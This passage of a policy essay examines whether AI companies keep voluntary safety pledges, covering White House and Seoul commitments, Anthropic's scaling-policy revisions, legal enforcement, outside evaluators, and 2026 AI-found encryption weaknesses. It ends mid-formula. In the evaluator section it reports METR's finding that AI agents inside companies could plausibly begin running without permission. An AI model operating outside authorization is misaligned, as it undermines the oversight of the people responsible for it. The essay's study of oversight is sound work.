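The best evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from eight commitments they made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

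The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. That subject had three questions, so the average corresponds to 8 of a possible 48 points.

A company that protected its model weights well but said nothing publicly about it would have scored zero, even though keeping quiet about security can be sensible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some low scorers hardly develop models at all. They recommend more precise commitments, tailored to each kind of company, and a public account of what each signatory has done.

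The commitments also had a weak trigger. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company slightly behind its rivals might have no obligations. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. No commitment required anyone to withhold research, and several called for disclosure, including public reports on what models can do.

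In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by a summit in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and only nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds, arguably the most important part.

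A company can publish a framework without following it. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the agreement had no body to decide who was right.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge

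Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The preface to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without such protections. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times.

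| Date | Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a general case that models are far from the thresholds |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal weights |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals; adds public goals and risk reports |
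| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; lets a company trust request outside review |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and others were sensible repairs. But Anthropic dropped the protection against insiders in the same month it first had to apply the relevant standard. It argued that the dangers at that level did not call for such protection, which may be true, but outsiders had no say. Anthropic's chief executive and its officer for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the trust. The policy therefore fails the condition that a company must not be able to amend its promise alone.

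The February 2026 rewrite was the largest. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available by the time they ended.
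- The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about safety.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of weight security as "currently not possible".

Anthropic deserves some credit for openly changing its promise when it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy. It also pointed to successes, including filters it had built against weapons advice to comply with its own rules, and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* recounts that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

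The comparison to Ulysses is apt, because he had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't act on what he would want later. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, argued that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, so making it depend on rivals was a massive change. This is slightly too strong, since a footnote added in 2024 had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful rival passed a threshold first, though few readers would have taken a footnote for the main rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

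If so, investors did not obviously object, since Anthropic's public offering nine months later raised more money than any previous offering. They may even have welcomed the change. The case resembles Karpoff's polluters more than his companies that falsified their accounts, although Anthropic announced the revision openly and nobody knows what its shares would have sold for without it.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

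On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold for AI greatly speeding up AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its share sale, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, but they show how much judgement goes into deciding whether a pledge's condition has been met.

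The promise that Anthropic dropped in February required the company to have stronger safeguards ready or pause if it crossed a similar threshold. Under the current policy, the main automatic consequence is that an outsider must review any risk report that Anthropic heavily redacts.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on better models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

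A company can evidently restrain itself, to its own disadvantage, without a binding promise. Anthropic has also met some of its nonbinding goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months early. But Anthropic chose that goal and graded the result itself, and it can end the pause whenever it likes.

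Other developers have also loosened or rewritten their rules. OpenAI's 2024 rules allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, which is a matter of judgement, and no longer tracks persuasion as a separate danger. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added a review before each model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Google DeepMind has widened its list of dangers to include harmful manipulation and misaligned models, but has warned in its framework since 2025 that adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar rules.

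### Making a broken pledge a false statement

The law can add a penalty when concern for reputation isn't enough to make a company keep its pledge. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

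A 50% chance of a single $1 million fine would deter a company only from publishing results worth less than $500,000 to it. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its February revision under this rule.

The known frameworks don't promise to withhold research, so there is no such promise to enforce under SB 53. A company could change that by adding one to the framework it files under the law. A court might still have to decide whether a promise about papers belongs there, because the law concerns managing risks from particular models. Anthropic handles the state's requirements in a separate compliance document, so the duty to comply may not cover everything in its better-known policy.

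The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including broken promises to consumers. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their choices. The FTC often cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

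In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Neither report mentions promises about publishing research. Such promises would be harder for the FTC to police, because people who pay for a chatbot probably didn't choose it for the company's promise to withhold certain papers.

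Investors have stronger rights. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the offering documents contained a materially false statement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In an $81 billion offering, damages could be enormous. But courts distinguish statements of fact from aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the ethics code it was promoting, because such codes are aspirational. Courts would probably treat a pledge full of words like "aim" and "strive" the same way.

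Shareholders also need a loss to sue over, and a dangerous publication that made money might not cause one. They also can't complain about a risk that the company disclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would use outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. An investor who had read the prospectus could hardly claim to have relied on a promise to slow down alone.

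### Money in escrow

A developer could make the penalty more certain by paying the money into escrow, an account held by a neutral party, and losing it if an agreed arbiter found that the developer had broken its pledge. If the account earned 4% a year and the company could earn 10% elsewhere, holding the $80 million penalty needed in the earlier example would cost the company $4.8 million a year, even if it kept its promise. No leading AI developer appears to have tried this.

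A pledge backed by a company's reputation is weak when the company is failing, because it has little future income to lose and may badly need whatever it could gain by publishing. Self-bonding in coal mining has the same weakness. Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post a bond before they dig, which they get back after restoring the land. The requirement makes sense if reputation does little to punish environmental harm. But some states let large companies "self-bond", relying on their general financial strength instead of setting money aside. Three of the biggest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with large self-bonds outstanding.

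An escrow contract would need to set a sum that courts would enforce. American courts generally reject an agreed sum that exceeds any reasonable estimate of the harm, though they allow more room when the harm is hard to measure, as it would be here. The money should go to someone with no influence over the arbiter, since a recipient who could gain from a finding of breach would have a reason to allege one. The contract would also need a rule for increasing the deposit in proportion to any rise in the value of publishing.

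### Pledges that depend on rivals

One reason Anthropic gave for its rewrite was that restraint by one company may achieve little if others carry on. Frédéric Joliot had a similar worry in 1939, when he refused to keep fission results secret. Money doesn't solve this problem, but a conditional pledge addresses it by binding each company only if the others are bound too.

Anthropic's current policy has two pledges of this kind that could delay a model. Both concern models that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

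- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

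Both pledges may rarely apply. The first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic will seldom have one. The second applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of having a strong case, there would be only a 24% chance that all four had one. In the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless rival, Anthropic has not promised to delay, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

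A pledge among several companies is more likely to last if it can survive a defection. Suppose five companies agree to withhold a type of result, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word for a year. If one breach releases everyone, the agreement has a 59% chance of lasting the year. If it takes two breaches, the chance rises to 92%. But after the first breach, the other four companies would still be bound while a rival took the credit, and the dangerous result might already be public. This is a reason to release them only from the duty to withhold the particular result that has appeared.

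Karnofsky recommended escape clauses in early voluntary pledges so that careful companies would not lose to careless ones. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all reserve the right to relax their rules because of what others do, so one company's lapse can give the rest an excuse to relax theirs. A conditional pledge is stronger if each company has to prove that a rival broke the agreement before relaxing its own restraint. For a pledge not to publish, companies would also need to know what their rivals were withholding, and no company wants to show its competitors a list of its best unpublished results.

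## Who outside a company can check what it publishes and what it withholds?

Rival developers could more easily agree to withhold dangerous results if each knew that the others were doing so, without having to show one another unpublished work. A third-party monitor, an outside body that checks whether a promise applies and whether the company has kept it, could provide that assurance. In 2026 leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, mainly to test whether models are safe. None of the assignments announced so far appears to cover a promise about publication, but their terms give a good idea of the access and freedom a publication monitor could expect.

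### Three jobs for a monitor

Someone has to judge whether a trigger has been met, detect forbidden releases, and recognize when the company is withholding too much, and each of these tasks requires different access.

To judge whether a trigger has been met, the monitor must see the result and the tests behind it before the company publishes, and preferably run some tests of its own. It also has to start early. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise while the company is already using the model internally. A company may also discover a method months before it finishes a model that uses it, so a monitor that sees only finished models might not learn of the method until the company has published it.

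The monitor can notice a forbidden release mostly from public material, such as papers, code, conference talks and sites that host model weights. It also needs a description of what the company promised to withhold, because a researcher can reveal a method under another name or in a paper on a different subject.

Detecting excessive secrecy requires the widest access. The monitor needs a list of everything the company has withheld on grounds of danger, the reason for each decision, and the right to open any file, though it doesn't have to open them all. Suppose a company has withheld 200 results, 20 of them because they were embarrassing. A monitor who reads 15 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 20. This works only if the list is complete, so employees must be free to tell the monitor about missing entries.

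### Government testing institutes

Taxpayers fund government institutes, and officials choose who runs them, so a company can't replace an institute that displeases it. In the United States, CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and publishes some of its results. Government staff can also compare a result about pathogens or network attacks with classified knowledge to help judge whether it is new.

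Companies still influence what these institutes see. A draft of the June 2026 executive order would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release. The signed order gives it 30, after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

Institutes are probably worst at noticing when a company withholds too much. Their staff, like the CIA's reviewers, have reason to be overcautious, and their governments may want to keep a finding for their own use.

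### What private evaluators may publish

The nonprofit METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without permission, but could not make such an operation hard to stop.

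Unlike with some earlier evaluations, the companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But they could redact their own confidential information, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies made it slower to object to redactions.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though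 by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

The companies' main reason was fear that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods would still know them when working at another. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk.

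*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to Anthropic need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI replied that it normally cuts confidential details but does not seek to approve entire reports, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts.

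Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there were six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

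METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators freely shared their broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That might be a safety reason, a commercial one or both, and readers can't tell which. They do know that evidence is missing, because METR had kept the right to say so and listed the important topics it could not discuss.

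METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

The same work exposed a small case of excessive secrecy. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence was not false, but only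 someone who had read both versions could have seen how much it left out.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
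- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its own limits essential to the pilot. Apollo has already used that right. In early December, it said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a firm answer on whether OpenAI's models would act against the company's intentions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised.

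### Who pays the evaluators

Donors fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though AI companies also give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Goodfire is also in an awkward position because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

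Every evaluator is another possible source of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR still reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and others later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither group reached anything sensitive, but a monitor holding several companies' lists of dangerous findings would be a far more attractive target.

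### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The two-page agreement uses the administration's new name for AI. It asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

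1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year but set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

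The accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) warned that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound because an auditor could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only a few of them and then issue a favourable report.

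Even a rigorous audit under the accord might not cover what a company publishes. The accord concerns how companies control their models, so an auditor could approve all of those controls while the company published a dangerous method. A company that wanted outside checks on its promises not to publish could add those checks to the auditor's contract at little extra cost.

| Monitor | Who pays | Who chooses it | What it may see | What it may publish |
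|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US taxpayers | The government | Models that developers agree to share | Some results; the full terms are not public |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Internal tools, a private risk report and other unpublished data | Its conclusions, with Anthropic's redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal work, as an embedded evaluator | Anthropic keeps a right to sign off reports by new firms |
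| Accord auditors | The company that hires them | The company | Internal controls, to an extent not defined | Reports go to a board committee; no public report promised |

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers can't quietly drop a legally required audit, as they could in METR's pilot. But if they hire and pay the auditors, as companies usually do, they can still look for lenient ones. And like the accord, an audit requirement restrains publication only if the company has made a promise about publication that the auditor can check.

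### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a different kind of outside body. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapts the way security researchers report software flaws:

1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, learns that a model has a capability that could threaten public safety, and reports the evidence to a coordinator in the US government.
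2. The coordinator assesses the report and passes it on if it is noteworthy.
3. Working groups of "defender" agencies analyse the danger and prepare countermeasures, with help from companies where needed.

For example, if a developer found that its model could plan an attack on a city's water supply, the coordinator might alert the agencies responsible for water systems before anyone published the result. Under the proposal, Congress would appoint the coordinator, clarify the law for people who report, and strengthen reporting requirements. NIST, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would lead work on a common language for rating the reports.

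The proposal is designed to give early warning and would not let the coordinator control publication, but it could still support a promise to withhold. The coordinator would have a dated record of what the company knew, which would help prove later that a trigger had applied. An embargo could end when the defenders said they were ready, instead of on a date the company picked. But reporting is voluntary, so the developers that most want to publish can decline to report, which is also the weakness of the NSA's review of cryptography papers. The government's clearinghouse, opened in 2026, handles software flaws, so it would not receive a finding about pathogens.

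### How chemical weapons inspectors protect trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a problem much like the one Anthropic and OpenAI describe. Ordinary factories can make ingredients for chemical weapons, so inspectors need to enter them, but the owners don't want competitors to learn their processes. Member governments fund the inspectors through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A government can reject individual inspectors in advance but can't hire its own.

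The treaty's most detailed rules concern challenge inspections, which one member can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The procedure, called managed access, works roughly as follows:

1. The accusing government names a site. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.
2. The inspectors negotiate with the host government over which areas and records they will see.
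3. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so that a sample doesn't reveal a commercial recipe. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.
4. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding has nothing to do with weapons.
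5. The inspectors report the facts relevant to compliance and how much access and cooperation they received.

Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation, and a special commission can hear disputes over leaks.

OPCW inspectors made about 240 visits a year to industrial sites before the pandemic, and the chemical industry has largely accepted these inspections. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapon stockpile that members had declared. But in the treaty's first quarter-century no government requested a challenge inspection, so the full procedure had been tried only in exercises. The United States had already weakened the procedure with a law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad.

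Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but gave an incomplete declaration of its chemical weapons. Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of the declared chemicals, about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. A monitor of AI research would likewise find it much easier to check the results a company lists than to discover results it left out.

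Managed access, which lets a weapons inspector learn only whether nerve agent is present, would also work well for judging whether a trigger has been met. An evaluator would not need to learn the training recipe to find out whether a method lets novices break into a hospital network. A training method is harder to check, because it may be both the danger and the trade secret. The evaluator would then have to read it, and the company would have to rely on secrecy agreements and a ban on the evaluator working for rivals.

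### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a monitor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to the new system, which made four changes:

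- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. The factories they audited cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

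The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. A second technician can repeat a chimney reading, but AI has no equivalent measurement, and two honest experts could disagree about whether a method is dangerous. A second evaluator could still judge a sample of cases without knowing the first one's answers, which would at least expose auditors who always side with the company.

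Money should not be a serious obstacle. If the accord's six signatories split the cost of a fund the size of METR's recent commitments, each would pay about $12 million, which is trivial for companies of their size. The shortage of qualified evaluators is a bigger problem. With only a handful of capable groups, even random assignment might give a company the same one every few years, so each group would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A ban on working at two companies at once would shrink the pool further.

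The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish factories. Even an honest auditor gives outsiders nothing to act on if the auditor reports a broken publication promise only to the company's own board.

### Can a monitor warn the public if it has promised silence?

A monitor that learns secrets has to promise not to reveal them, and that promise can make the monitor useless. Suppose an enforcer relies entirely on what the monitor reports. In the earlier example, good access gave a 0.9 probability of showing that a promise applied and a 0.72 overall probability that a breach would be detected and punished. If the contract lets the monitor speak in only half of those cases, the overall probability falls to 0.36. The penalty needed to deter a $40 million breach then rises from about $56 million to about $111 million.

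A common argument is that a monitor can report whether a company complied without revealing what it withheld. For example, the monitor could publish answers to the same questions every three months: whether the company provided everything the monitor requested, whether any trigger was met, whether the company kept its promise, and whether it withheld anything without good reason. METR's November reports show that a version of this is possible, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold even though the company had redacted much of the evidence.

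Such reports have two weaknesses. First, readers have to trust the monitor's judgement, so its funding and selection matter a great deal. Second, even a "yes" without details can give rivals information. If the monitor reported that a company had found a dangerous method for the first time, rivals would learn that such a method exists, much as the silence of American physics journals helped Georgy Flerov guess that there was a bomb programme. The monitor could reduce this risk by reporting on several companies together, or by saying only whether they complied.

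A monitor should report on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, so that outsiders notice if a company suppresses a report. If it reported only when something was wrong, they would not notice a suppressed warning. For the schedule to work, the company must announce the arrangement at the start and give up the right to withdraw quietly. The monitor also needs to be able to show the full evidence to someone who can impose a fine, such as a regulator or a judge, because a public statement that the company broke its promise is not enough to support one.

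## What did the encryption findings of 2026 show about outside control of AI publication?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported the findings to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose, and kept their methods secret. According to press reports, the government also asked them to pause this kind of research. Nobody has announced a contract, order or fine that would have stopped either company from publishing, so the case gives some idea of what a government can achieve without one.

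### What happened between July and December

Part of the story comes from official statements and published papers, and part only from people whom reporters did not name.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes two attacks on encryption methods | On record |
| From the summer | AI companies tell the government privately about fast progress in the relevant mathematics | Unnamed sources |
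| October | Anthropic pauses AI research on cryptography | One unnamed source |
| 16 November | Anthropic shows its lattice papers to outside cryptographers | On record |
| November | Google's cryptography research nearly stops | Unnamed sources |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers | On record |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed other discoveries | On record |
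| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm those discoveries and withhold their methods | On record |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on the research | Two unnamed sources |
| 8 December | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down | On record |

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that should resist quantum computers, which could eventually break much of the encryption used today. In a press release that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency gave recent discoveries by AI companies as one reason for the hurry. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, judged that the discoveries posed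 no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the advice. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes a mathematical cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own joint statement. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the government coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings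 had unsettled markets.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, and the companies did not mention a pause in research.

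Reuters went further later that day. Its two sources said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the story. They also described three rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
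- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said that foreign spies were actively targeting AI companies and that its work with the companies was meant to protect them. But DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow cryptography research. Its denial does not rule out a request limited to that research.

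The pauses probably happened in some form. The Information and The New York Times had already reported some of them, and none of the three companies denied them to Reuters. The proposed rules are less certain, because agencies consider many ideas they never adopt.

### What the companies published and what they withheld

One of the July papers attacked HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was well advanced in the evaluation for a future standard but that nobody had yet adopted. Green (2026) explained in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's security measured in bits. For example, breaking a version that used to take 2¹²⁸ steps would now take about 2⁶⁴. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. The other paper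 improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard method for encrypting data. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds of scrambling to see how much safety margin the real one has.

Publishing the HAWK attack had an obvious benefit and little risk of harm, because standards bodies could reconsider the method before anyone depended on it. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was struck that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended tools specialists already knew, which suggests someone else could have found it.

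The November papers concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some post-quantum codes are secure only if certain problems about these grids are too hard to solve. "Structured" lattices have extra patterns that make the codes more efficient but may also give attackers something to exploit. Anthropic found a method that a large quantum computer could use against certain structured lattices. For a fixed number of components, its running time grows roughly as

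```
n^(O(log n))
```

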